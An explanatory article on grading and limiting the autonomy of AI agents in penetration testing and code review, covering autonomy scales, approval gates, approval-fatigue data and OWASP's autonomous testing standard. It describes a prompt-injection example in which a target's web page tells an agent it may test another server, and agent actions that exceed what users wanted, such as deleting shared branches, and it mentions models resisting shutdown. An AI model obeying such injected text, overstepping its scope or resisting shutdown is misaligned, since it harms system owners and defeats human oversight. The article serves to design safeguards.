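# How much autonomy to give AI tools in software security testing

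## What security testing involves and how a tool's autonomy is measured

Security testing means looking for weaknesses in a computer system with the owner's permission. Organisations test software before they release it, after they change it, and periodically while it is in use. Until recently, specialists did this work by hand with programs that each did one narrow job, but they now also have AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (software that has learned from large amounts of text to write prose and code) connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It chooses each action based on what it has found so far. Agents can read a system's plans, read its code and attack the finished product with little or no help. Whoever orders a test must therefore decide which of these steps an agent may take on its own and which need a person's approval first.

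### Design review, code review and penetration testing

In a design review, the reviewer examines a system's plans for security weaknesses, either before the code is written or separately from it. *The Web Security Testing Framework*, a guide from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, lists the inputs: security requirements, documents and diagrams of the architecture, and a threat model. To build a threat model, reviewers write down realistic ways someone might attack the system. They then check that the design blocks each threat, the business accepts the risk, or a third party such as an insurer takes it on. The review produces a list of weaknesses for the system's architect. For example, a reviewer might notice that the design checks users' permissions in many separate places and suggest a single component that does it once. Developers will build in any flaw the reviewer misses,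 and fixing it later costs far more. A false alarm leads the team to redesign something that was sound.

Code review comes later, while developers are writing the software. The reviewer reads the source code, or a proposed change to it, and compares it with checklists of known mistakes and with the relevant industry's rules. The review produces a set of findings. A finding is any weakness that a tool or tester reports, and one that proves wrong is a false positive. OWASP rates code review as the method that gives the best return on time and depends least on the reviewer's skill. OWASP's *What is Security Source Code Review?* recommends it particularly for problems of privacy and information leakage. However, reading the code won't reveal installation mistakes or flaws that appear only where two components meet.

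A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a running system to find its weaknesses. The tester may start with only a list of network addresses, to imitate an outsider, or with an ordinary employee's account, to imitate an insider. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into four phases. During planning, the parties agree the rules, and no testing takes place. During discovery, the testers gather information and look for possible weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit what they have found. If they succeed, they often gain access to something new and return to discovery. Reporting runs alongside the other phases and ends in a document that describes each weakness, rates its risk and recommends a fix.

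The attack phase is what the client pays for, since a successful attack proves that a weakness is real and shows how far an intruder could get by combining several. It is also the phase that can do harm. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a test can damage systems or put them out of action, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. They suggest testing outside busy hours, or on a copy of the production system (the live system that serves real users). They also thought that one penetration test a year might be enough, because of its cost and potential impact. AI agents reduce the cost, but not the harm a crashed server causes.

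A mistake in a design review or code review produces bad advice, which someone still has to read and act on, and they may catch the mistake first. A bad step in a penetration test has already happened by the time anyone reads about it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a governance scheme from engineers at ExxonMobil, makes the same distinction for AI agents in general. Errors by an agent that only recommends can make human decisions worse, but errors by an agent that acts are unwanted actions, and the harm depends on supervision and on whether anyone can undo them. The paper notes that a programming agent's change to a code repository is easy to reverse, unlike a command to an industrial chemical process.

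Whether an agent only advises or also acts depends on what it can access, whatever its task is called. An agent assigned to review code may also be able to run that code or commit its own fixes. With that access it can act on a system, so reassurances about code review no longer apply to it.

### Scope, scanners and agents

The owner's permission has limits, and those limits are the test's scope: the systems, actions and times that the owner has authorised. The parties write them into the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defines as the detailed guidelines and constraints that govern a test, settled before it starts. The template that Scarfone and colleagues provide gives an idea of the contents. It has places for:

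- the addresses that testers may attack, and an "exclude list" of those they must leave alone;
- the hours of testing and the people to call;
- permitted and forbidden activities, including whether testers may install or change files;
- the conditions for halting the test, and what the team does if it harms the network;
- the signatures of the test leader and the client's senior management.

The template also has a place to list the testers' tools. In 2008 a client could tell most of what a tool would do from its name, because the typical tool was a scanner, a conventional program that runs checks written in advance and reports matches. A vulnerability scanner identifies the operating system and applications on each machine, compares them with a database of known weaknesses, and lists the matches. It produces many false positives. It also rates each weakness separately, so it reports three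 flaws as minor even if together they let an intruder in. Some checks can crash a machine, though scanners often let the user switch those checks off. Anyone who wants to know what a scanner might do can look at its settings before it runs.

An AI agent has no such list. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) illustrates the difference with a website as the target. An older scanner crawls through the pages and flags whatever resembles a known problem. An agent picks the parts that seem promising, writes an attack program for that site, runs it and interprets the result. Nobody wrote those steps down beforehand, so approving the tool did not mean approving them. A clause such as "automated tools are permitted" covers both scanners and agents, so it does very little to specify what is allowed. People have started to grade autonomy for this reason.

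### Levels borrowed from driving

Scales for measuring a security tool's autonomy are usually modeled on the one for cars. SAE, an engineering society, publishes a standard called J3016 that sorts driving automation into six levels, from fully manual driving to driving that needs no human. Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist, adapted it to security in June 2025. He ranks tools mainly by which of four jobs they can do by themselves: planning, scanning, exploiting weaknesses, and mitigating them.

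- **Level 0, no tools.** A person does everything unaided. He considers this impossible in practice, since even a text editor is a tool.
- **Level 1, manual tools.** The tool carries out commands and the person makes every decision. His examples are Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attack programs, and Nmap, which maps the machines on a network and the services they offer.
- **Level 2, assisted by a language model.** PentestGPT suggests a strategy and writes code, and the person carries out each action.
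- **Level 3, semi-automated.** AutoPT and VulnBot can scan, exploit and report in well-defined situations. A person handles unusual cases, checks the results and decides on repairs.
- **Level 4, "cybersecurity AIs".** The system aims to cover the whole cycle, repairs included, with minimal human help. His example is CAI, an open-source framework.
- **Level 5, autonomous.** The system does every task in all conditions without people. No such system existed when he wrote, and he thought that none might ever.

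The levels are based on a distinction in robotics between automation and autonomy. A factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times is automated, but it would be autonomous only if it could adapt to a situation its designers never programmed. Mayoral-Vilches argues that vendors sell automated tools as autonomous, and that buyers who believe them will withdraw human oversight from tools that still need it.

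His main exhibit is XBOW, a commercial agent that in 2025 reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. XBOW's makers called it fully autonomous. They also said that their own security team had reviewed its reports before submission, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. For Mayoral-Vilches any point at which a person can veto the result puts a human in the loop, even if the review comes after the work, so XBOW stays at Level 3 or 4. He has an interest here: his company, Alias Robotics, develops CAI, and the only tool he lists at Level 4 is his own. (He does call it "semi-autonomous", and the facts about the review come from XBOW.)

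One drawback of using the scale to decide what a tool may do is that it combines the range of the tool's abilities and the amount of human help in a single number. A client who hears "Level 4" learns that the tool can plan, scan, exploit and mitigate, but not whether it will stop and ask for approval before deleting something.

### COAST

Securify's *COAST* (Cybersecurity Operations Autonomy Scale for Tooling) also has six levels (CL0 to CL5) inspired by cars, but it leaves out the list of jobs. Securify, which sells security testing, rates tools only by who decides what to do next and what brings a person in. From CL3 upwards, the level depends on approval gates, where the tool must stop until a person agrees to the next action. The example tools in this table are inferences from Securify's definitions, and several depend on how the operator sets up the tool.

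| Level | Who decides the next step | What brings a person in | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL0, manual operation | The person | Every step | A WHOIS query, which looks up who registered a web address |
| CL1, automated within a fixed scope | Rules that a person wrote, for one type of operation | Any move to a different type of operation | Nmap, checking a range of addresses for open ports |
| CL2, automated across phases | Rules that a person wrote, for a chain of different operations | The end of the chain | Nessus, a vulnerability scanner, set to find machines, identify their services and check for known weaknesses |
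| CL3, autonomous reasoning with supplied tools | The agent, which can reach the target only through tools it was given | A high-impact action | AutoPT, with its supplied tools and an approval gate |
| CL4, autonomous reasoning with new tools | The agent, which can also write new tools that reach the target | A high-impact action | CAI, with an approval gate |
| CL5, fully autonomous operation | The agent, within a goal and scope that a person set | Nothing during the run | XBOW, as its makers described it in 2025 |

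Some tools rate quite differently on the two scales. Mayoral-Vilches puts PentestGPT at Level 2, above Nmap. On COAST it belongs at CL0, below Nmap, because a person carries out every step and the language model only gives advice. XBOW, by contrast, rates higher on COAST. It is at CL5 there because COAST concerns approval during the run, but for Mayoral-Vilches the review of its finished reports rules out Level 5. COAST's measure is more useful to the owner of the target, because a review before submission can stop a wrong report but comes too late to stop a damaging action.

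In COAST, the step from CL3 to CL4 depends on whether the agent can make new tools, and the step from CL4 to CL5 depends on whether it must stop for approval. An agent with a short, fixed set of tools and no approval gate therefore fits the wording of CL5, although it can do less to a target than a CL4 agent that writes its own attack code. A client who wants to forbid attack code written by the agent should say so explicitly in the rules of engagement rather than rely on the COAST level.

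The levels record how far people take part in running the tool, and Securify is explicit that they do not measure risk or quality. A person who types a destructive command by hand is working at CL0, even though the result may be catastrophic. A skilled tester with a CL1 tool may find a critical weakness that a CL5 system misses. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) reaches the same view of risk using a different six-level scale, which he drafted for all kinds of AI agents as head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. He considers an agent's wide freedom a small concern when its actions are low-stakes and reversible, but a large one when they involve payments or live systems.

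Two shorter scales accompany the main one. Audit levels, AL0 to AL3, grade how fully someone can reconstruct an agent's reasoning and actions from the logs. They apply from CL3 upwards, where the reasoning is lost unless the system records it. Data-handling levels, DH0 to DH2, set where the client's sensitive data may go. They apply at every level of the main scale, since a simple CL1 tool can send data to an outside company as easily as an agent can. A contract can state all three levels in one line, such as "CL4, AL2, DH1".

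### Capability level and permitted level

A tool's capability level is the most autonomy it can exercise. Its permitted level is the autonomy it may use in a given test, which can be lower. For example, Securify describes a tester running a CL5 tool at CL4, with approval gates switched on, because the client's rules of engagement require it. Securify recommends that vendors state the capability level, clients set a maximum level, and testers record the level at which they ran the tool.

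Zheng and colleagues point out that workplaces already separate ability from permission, since an employee may be able to do a job and still need approval first. In their scheme, capability sets only an upper limit on autonomy. The organisation chooses a level within that limit based on the possible impact, whether actions are reversible, and who will answer for them. They applied this to a data-engineering agent in their own company, which they assessed as highly capable but deliberately held to a lower level. A weak tool, in turn, may get a great deal of freedom if its task is narrow enough. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) imagine an agent that can only use a calculator, which could acceptably run all day without supervision.

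The permitted level can also vary within a test. Collecting public information about a company disturbs nothing, so a client might allow CL5 for that phase. The same client might insist on strict human control once the agent starts to interact with live machines, gains administrator privileges or opens files containing personal data. Securify therefore recommends setting a level for each phase. Reavis wonders about setting one for each kind of action, but worries that this would be unwieldy.

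Feng and colleagues approach autonomy from the user's side. They define it as the extent to which an agent's designers meant it to operate without user involvement, and they name five levels after the role that remains for the user:

- An **operator** does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
- A **collaborator** shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
- A **consultant** gives feedback and direction while the agent leads.
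- An **approver** steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
- An **observer** can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

The approver corresponds roughly to CL3 and CL4 on Securify's scale, and the observer to CL5. COAST has no equivalent of the collaborator or the consultant, because its only level between a person who directs everything and an agent that directs itself is the approval gate. This omits much of how people work with agents. For example, a tester who reads an agent's plan, removes two items and lets it continue is doing more than an observer but isn't approving individual actions.

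Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy without relying on the developer's claim. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it fails to reach a chosen score, they run it again with a person who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it succeeds. The least involvement the agent needs to reach the score determines its level. An agent may fail the first round because it cannot do the work or because its designers made it wait for approval that never came, and evaluators would have to read the logs to tell which. COAST does not yet include a test like this. Its first version relies on trust, and Securify names the lack of independent verification as a gap. For now, a client who reads "CL4" in a proposal is mostly reading a claim by the vendor or the tester.

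None of these scales determines how much autonomy a tool should be allowed, and people who work with these tools disagree about this, especially for attacks on production systems. Some think a person should approve each consequential action before the agent takes it. Others would vary the agent's independence by the type of action and level of risk, with separate software enforcing the limits. Still others would let agents run whole tests within an agreed scope and have people review the work afterwards.

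## The case for a person approving each consequential action

Supporters of approval argue that an agent should stop before each consequential action and wait for someone who understands what it is about to do. Consequential actions are those that could damage a system, expose private data or touch something outside the scope of the test. Supporters rarely want a person to approve everything else. An agent may send thousands of harmless requests to a website during a test, and a person who had to agree to each one would be slower than a tester with no agent.

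### What its supporters ask for

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026), an unsigned guide for companies thinking of buying AI penetration tests, states that the system "must not be fully autonomous". The Alliance wants a real-time emergency stop and mandatory human approval for any action that is ambiguous, high-risk or "post-exploitation", which means what a tester does after breaking in, such as opening files, gaining administrator rights or moving to the next machine. Besides approval, the Alliance wants a fixed list of destructive commands that the agent can never run.

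Two weeks later the Alliance published *Agentic AI Pen Testing* (2026), an essay by Jay Kaplan, chief executive of the testing company Synack. Kaplan writes that "speed without judgment creates false confidence." His "gold standard" is a test that AI speeds up and people vouch for. Agents map the client's systems, try known weaknesses and draft the evidence. Human researchers then reproduce each finding from a clean start, look for ways to combine weaknesses, and explain to the client what an attacker could do with them.

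Most of that is checking results after the agent has acted. In *The Role of Agentic AI in Penetration Testing*, an undated page for customers, Synack is more specific about approval beforehand. The company calls AI penetration testing "inherently unsafe" for production systems without strict controls. On a live system, it wants agents to run only non-destructive checks and to get explicit human approval.

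Synack sells the work of human researchers, so it would lose business if clients decided that agents needed no people. The Alliance's guide isn't fully independent of Synack, because the only practitioner it quotes used to be on the company's testing team.

Mayoral-Vilches, whose own company develops an agent, warns against dropping human oversight. He points to robotics, where automated machines have failed badly in situations nobody had programmed them for, and expects the same in security, where adversaries deliberately look for such situations. He also observes that buyers often become the overseers without realising it, because they write the agent's instructions and judge its output, even when the product was advertised as needing no supervision.

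### Why a person should decide first

If an agent deletes records that have no backup, or emails a client's customer list to the wrong address, a later review can't undo the damage. The check therefore has to come before the action, but it doesn't have to be done by a person. Software can refuse a forbidden command faster and more consistently than a person can. A person is useful where no simple rule separates the safe action from the harmful one, for example when the same command would clear a scratch folder on one machine and a week of orders on another.

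Telling those two machines apart takes knowledge of the business. An agent might see an old server with little traffic, while an employee knows that it runs the payroll on the last Friday of the month. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes mistakes of this kind by its own programming agent in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In one case the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

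The argument that a person has context the agent lacks holds only if the approver knows the client's systems. A consultant from an outside testing firm may know no more about the old server than the agent does, so for actions on live systems the approver should be someone at the client, or someone who can quickly reach a person there. The client can also write down some of this knowledge in advance, for example in the exclude list in the rules of engagement, which leaves less to ask about later.

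Kaplan also argued in January 2026 that people are better than agents at abusing a business process in ways its designers never imagined, exploiting flaws that depend on precise timing, and chaining weaknesses across systems. Models have improved quickly since then, and any list of what agents can't do needs revising with each release. The argument from context is more durable, because even a very capable agent doesn't know about the payroll unless someone has told it.

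Supporters also want a person to be accountable for each action. Mayoral-Vilches borrows from robotics the principle of "meaningful human control", which keeps critical decisions under human authority. For example, he says that when an agent discovers a critical weakness, a person may need to decide whom to tell and how to fix it. Synack also lists legal responsibility as something human testers provide. With an approval gate, the log can record who approved an action, when, and what they knew. If no one has to approve actions, the client can trace a crash only to whoever started the run, who may not have known that the agent would try the action that caused it.

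The person named in a log as approving an action can fairly be held responsible only if they had the information, time and power to refuse it. Otherwise they take the blame for a decision that the agent in effect made.

### Approval in design review, code review and penetration testing

During a design review, an agent that reads plans and comments on them needs a person's approval only for actions beyond that, such as sending confidential plans to an outside service. The consequential decision comes at the end, when the team changes the architecture or accepts a risk. The agent can draft a statement that the business accepts the risk, but someone with authority over the business has to sign it.

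In code review, reading code is harmless, and most edits to the reviewer's own copy are easy to undo. Approval matters when the agent wants to run unfamiliar code, change the shared version, or act on a colleague's work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes Kai, an engineer who lets the agent write all his code without step-by-step approval. When it reviews other people's proposed changes on his behalf, he goes back to checking each review himself.

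A penetration test needs the most approval gates, nearly all of them in the attack phase. During discovery, a person mainly has to settle doubts about scope. Synack wants the agent to stop and ask when it is unclear whether a target is authorised, for instance because the client's list of machines is out of date. In the attack phase, the agent should get approval before any step that could crash a live server or alter data, and the Alliance would require approval again before the agent uses any access it gains. Synack also wants people to take over the test if the agent finds signs of a real intruder.

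What the agent shows the approver matters as much as when it stops. In Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026), the company advises security chiefs to think of an AI system as a "very new, very junior person". They should ask at what point they'd want that person to stop and check, and what they'd need to see to know the work was on track. For an attack on a live server, a useful request would include:

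- the target, and the entry in the scope that covers it;
- the exact action, with a plain description of what it does;
- the worst plausible effect, and how the team would undo it;
- what the test would lose if the answer were no.

A request that shows only a line of code leaves the approver to work all this out, and an approver in a hurry won't.

### The right to stop an agent

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has asked for a weaker control for every use of advanced AI. He wrote on X on 10 October 2026 that an authorised person should always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task". Constantin reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026) that he wants companies to treat advanced models as insider risks, like employees with powerful access who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. The post followed a series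 of incidents, several of them hacks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026).

The Alliance asks for both an approval gate, where the agent waits for a person's approval, and an emergency brake, where it continues unless a person stops it. An agent can delete a database before anyone can read the log entry, so a brake can shorten a bad run but can't prevent the first bad step. A brake works best against harm that builds up, such as a scan that gradually overloads a server.

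Nadella's other proposals are closer to limits enforced by software than to step-by-step approval. He wants the controls on what a model can reach to sit outside the model, every meaningful action to be recorded in a tamper-proof log, and no model to check its own work. *Responsible AI in 2026* describes tools Microsoft offers customers for evaluating and controlling agents, so Microsoft would profit if companies followed this advice.

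A person's power to halt an agent also depends on the agent stopping when told. Microsoft addressed this in a draft code of conduct for its own models, released on 14 September 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the draft would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to regard any breach of the code as a failure. The second rule is there because an agent may otherwise go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) reports that a model would also have to stay within the bounds its operator set, and that any helper agents it delegated work to would be subject to the same limits and shutdown orders. The rule on helpers is important in a penetration test, because stopping one agent achieves little if its helpers carry on.

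Microsoft's code of conduct is so far only a statement of intent. Woollacott notes in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) that in September Microsoft was not yet training models on it and planned to publish a revision towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027. The draft also forbids the models to help with cyberattacks, which according to Gibson includes writing attack code. Unless Microsoft makes an exception for authorised tests, its models could not carry out the attack phase, even with a person's approval.

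### Whether people read what they approve

The usual objection to approval gates is that people stop paying attention to them. Someone who has agreed to thirty harmless requests in a row is likely to agree to the next one without reading it, which is known as approval fatigue. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion more than the evidence justifies. If both are common, a gate adds a delay and a sign-off but very little safety. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, makes roughly this argument.

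Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a long time asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, and a careful reader would have accepted them too, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. The ways users avoided the requests are more revealing. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough for the agent to run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

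Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

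Anthropic's automated check, which the company was about to make the default, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only 6 that the check missed, so adding human approval would have raised the total to 943, a small gain for 1,053 interruptions.

These results are bad for approval gates, but they don't apply directly to security testing. Anthropic sells the product and published the study to justify removing the requests. The participants worked in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them. A penetration tester who could take down a client's website has more reason to read each command. On the other hand, the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and a real mistake may look like routine work and be harder to catch. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to approve a stream of short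 commands, but it doesn't measure how well a specialist reviews a handful of requests a day with the evidence attached.

Anthropic's figures from real use are consistent with the experiment, but they are weaker evidence. The company examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users mostly chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

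Supporters of approval can take encouragement from Anthropic's finding that users rejected 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A plan is written in terms a person can judge, and users see it before they have got into the habit of clicking "approve". Some of them surely rejected plans because of taste rather than danger, so the figure is evidence that users read the plans, but not that they caught the harmful ones. Still, a tester would probably do better to approve an agent's plan for attacking a server than each of the fifty commands that carry it out, provided that the agent must seek approval again if the plan changes.

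Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and much of a penetration test on a live system is high-stakes in this sense. The company's earlier article describes a test of the automated check on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. Anthropic concedes that someone who carefully reviews every action would arguably be worse off switching to the automated check.

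The other complaint is that approval is slow. The Alliance lists tests that take hours rather than days among the main benefits of agents, and an agent may lose most of that advantage if it has to wait overnight for approval. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated check complete about 25% more code changes than others, although the teams that adopted it may already have been faster.

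### A worked example

Approving fewer actions gives the reviewer more time for each. The numbers below are invented to show how the trade works.

Suppose an agent proposes 400 actions during a test, 25 of them irreversible. Five of the irreversible actions and three of the reversible ones would do harm. Reviewing all 400 at 90 seconds each would take a person 10 hours. If the reviewer catches 60% of the harmful actions at that pace, 2 irreversible and 1.2 reversible ones get through on average.

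Now suppose the person reviews only the 25 irreversible actions, spends 10 minutes on each and catches 90% of the harmful ones. The work takes 4 hours 10 minutes. On average, 0.5 harmful irreversible actions get through, along with all 3 harmful reversible ones, which nobody reviewed.

| What the person reviews | Time | Irreversible harms | Reversible harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 actions | 10 h | 2 | 1.2 |
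| The 25 irreversible actions | 4 h 10 min | 0.5 | 3 |
| The same, but one harmful irreversible action has the label "reversible" | 4 h | 1.4 | 3 |
| The same, but two have the wrong label | 3 h 50 min | 2.3 | 3 |

Selective review takes less than half the time and prevents more of the permanent damage. But it leaves the client with more reversible mistakes to clean up, which is possible only if someone notices them and knows how to undo them.

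Selective review prevents more irreversible harm only if the reviewer is more careful with 25 requests than with 400. If the catch rate stayed at 60%, selective review would save time but still let through 2 irreversible harms. The 60% is also well above the 13.6% measured in Anthropic's experiment. At that lower rate, a person who reviewed all 400 actions would let through 4.3 irreversible harms and 2.6 reversible ones.

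Selective review also depends on sorting the actions correctly, because a harmful irreversible action with the wrong label skips review. One such error raises the expected number of irreversible harms from 0.5 to 1.4, and two raise it above the 2 expected if the person skims every action. If a share *m* of the five harmful irreversible actions gets the wrong label, the expected number is 5*m* + 0.1 × 5(1 − *m*), or 0.5 + 4.5*m*, which reaches 2 when *m* is one third.

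Labeling a reversible action as irreversible does much less harm than the opposite mistake, because the reviewer only spends 10 unnecessary minutes on it. The reviewer could take on 35 of these extra actions before the work took as long as approving all 400, so it makes sense to treat every doubtful case as irreversible. This is a good reason for the Alliance to list "ambiguous" actions alongside high-risk ones.

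The agent shouldn't be the only one deciding which actions are doubtful enough to need review. Anthropic lists honest mistakes about what an action will affect as one cause of dangerous actions, such as when an agent believes a shared resource was set aside for testing. An agent that believes this will delete the resource and label the deletion harmless, so it is most likely to mislabel the actions that most need review.

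## The case for graduated autonomy within enforced limits

Under graduated autonomy, people rather than the agent decide before a test begins which kinds of action the agent may take alone, which need approval and which are forbidden. Separate software then enforces those decisions. The agent may do more on its own as its record improves, and less after it makes mistakes.

Supporters of this view take approval fatigue seriously. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends that agents pause only where a person's judgement could change the outcome. AWS earns money when customers run agents on its services. The essay *Trust, Then Autonomy* argues that an agent should get more freedom only when evidence supports each increase, and under oversight that works even if the model misbehaves.

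So far this resembles selective approval, but the two views differ on whether a good record should let an agent take consequential actions without approval. Under selective approval, a person might have to approve every attack on a live server, however good the agent's record is. Under graduated autonomy, an agent that has made a hundred such attacks without trouble might make the next one without asking, provided it is the same kind of attack and its effects are reversible.

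### The OWASP standard

The most detailed version of this view is OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS, 2026). OWASP released version 0.1.0 in April, and the project page still listed it as the latest version in November. The standard is for platforms that carry out penetration tests with little human direction, whether a vendor sells them, a testing firm runs them as a service or a company builds its own. It sets out what a platform must do to stay within its limits and leave a reliable record. OWASP covers how to find flaws in other guides.

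OWASP's *APTS* has 173 requirements in eight groups, which it calls domains:

| Domain | Requirements | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Scope enforcement | 26 | Where and when the platform may test |
| Safety controls | 20 | Limiting damage, undoing it and stopping the platform |
| Human oversight | 19 | Approval, monitoring and the authority to make decisions |
| Graduated autonomy | 28 | Four levels of independence |
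| Auditability | 20 | Logs and evidence |
| Manipulation resistance | 23 | Attempts by the target to mislead the agent |
| Supply chain trust | 22 | The company that provides the AI model, and other outside suppliers |
| Reporting | 15 | Checking findings, and stating how certain they are and what the test covered |

Manipulation needs its own domain because a penetration tester's agent reads material that other people control. A web page on the target could contain a sentence telling the agent that it now has permission to test another server. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone places text in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction.

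A platform can meet the standard at one of three tiers. Tier 1 has 72 requirements, and a platform that meets them stays within scope, stops immediately on command and keeps an audit trail. Tier 2 adds 85 more, including requirements for tamper-proof logs and findings that an outsider can verify. Tier 3 adds the remaining 16 and is meant for critical infrastructure and for platforms at the highest level of autonomy.

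OWASP labels each requirement MUST or SHOULD, which in technical standards usually means an obligation or a strong recommendation. Tier 1 contains the obligations that matter most for enforced limits, such as the requirement that software outside the model restrict the agent to a list of permitted actions. Tier 3 is mostly recommendations. Eleven of the twelve requirements it adds in the domains on scope, safety, oversight, autonomy and auditing are labeled SHOULD. A buyer whose vendor claims Tier 3 should therefore ask which recommendations the platform follows.

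### What a tool may do at each level

The tiers grade a platform's safeguards, and the four autonomy levels grade its freedom. An anonymous critique, *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026), describes them as follows:

- **L1, Assisted.** A person chooses the target and the technique. The tool carries out that one technique and stops.
- **L2, Supervised.** The tool can combine techniques within one phase, such as several scans of the same server. It has to ask before it moves from gathering information to attacking.
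- **L3, Semi-Autonomous.** The tool can carry out an entire attack by itself, within limits that a person approved beforehand. It alerts someone when it reaches a limit.
- **L4, Autonomous.** The tool runs continuously against many targets, discovers new ones and changes its strategy as it learns. People read a summary each week.

The biggest change comes between L2 and L3. At L2, a person decides whether to attack a specific weakness on a specific server. At L3, the person approves a category of attacks, such as "known flaws in web servers on the test network", perhaps weeks before anyone knows which servers have those flaws. The category must therefore be narrow enough that any action in it would be acceptable, including actions nobody anticipated.

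A platform can claim L4 only if it meets Tier 3. Below L4, the right level depends on the target as well as the platform. Astra Security, which sells autonomous penetration tests, recommends that buyers begin with the standard's four classes of asset: critical, production, non-production and unknown. The class determines the highest level a client should permit and the lowest tier it should accept. A platform good enough for continuous tests of a staging copy may be unfit for an L3 test of a live financial system. It is sensible to assume an unknown machine is critical until someone identifies it, because forgotten servers often have no backup.

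### When the tool must wait for a person

OWASP requires advance approval at L1 and L2. It separately requires a human decision before any irreversible action, meaning one whose effects nobody can undo before they do harm. OWASP does not restrict this second rule to particular levels, so an L3 tool may break into a database server without approval but must get a human decision before deleting the data. Both rules are in Tier 1, as is a third, which requires a tool to refer to a person when it cannot determine whether something is in scope. Synack also wants tools to refer such questions to a person.

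Tier 2 adds a sliding scale in which the platform takes low-risk actions automatically, asks for approval for riskier ones, and refuses the riskiest. The platform must also keep a running risk score that falls over time. Fifty failed logins spread over a day may disturb nobody, but fifty in a minute could lock customers out of their accounts. A reviewer who sees one login at a time would probably approve them all, so a running score can catch harm that individual approval misses.

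An approval gate also needs a rule for when nobody answers. OWASP requires a time limit on each decision and a safe default if it runs out. According to Astra Security, the limit is 15 minutes for decisions about exploiting a weakness or moving to another machine. If the test runs into a legal problem, the platform has to stop at once and preserve the evidence. If silence counted as approval, a harmful action would still go ahead after 15 minutes when the reviewer was asleep or already dealing with an emergency.

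Stopping isn't always safe, however. An agent that halts halfway through an attack may leave behind a test account with administrator rights, which a real intruder could use. The safe default is to close the account before stopping, and the client and tester should agree on such steps beforehand. A company can shorten the wait for an answer by naming a substitute for the main reviewer, as AWS recommends. Meanwhile, the agent could continue with work that needs no approval.

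Two more rules, mandatory from Tier 2, cover changes of autonomy level. The platform must have a procedure for authorising a level, moving between levels and renewing the authorisation. After an incident, someone must investigate and adjust the level. A Tier 1 platform can therefore meet the standard and still keep its old level after an accident. Withdrawing freedom from an agent that has misused it is central to graduated autonomy, so a client who accepts a Tier 1 platform should write this requirement into the rules of engagement.

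### Who wrote the standard, and who checks it

No organization certifies platforms against the OWASP standard, and vendors can assess themselves without an outside audit. Astra Security acknowledges that buyers can't tell an unsupported claim from marketing. It advises them to ask for evidence, such as sample logs, for each numbered requirement and to run the acceptance tests in the standard's appendices before they deploy a platform. For example, a buyer can check whether the scope limits hold and how quickly the emergency stop works.

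Astra Security has a large interest in the standard. The company calls it "co-led by Astra Security" in *How to Evaluate Autonomous Penetration Testing Security Vendors in 2026* (2026). OWASP names two project leaders, Jinson Varghese Behanan and Shikhil Sharma. According to *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?*, both worked for Astra when the standard came out, as did every technical reviewer and named contributor. The critic worries that the requirements that are most expensive to meet may match features Astra already has and keep out small open-source projects. The critic doesn't accuse the company of doing this on purpose.

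The standard is free, and anyone can propose changes. By November 2026 OWASP listed 14 contributors, but not their employers. Requiring a tool to stop on command is also a good rule, whoever wrote it. The vendor's influence matters more for what the standard leaves out and where it draws the line between tiers, because a reader can't judge those choices just by asking whether each rule is sensible.

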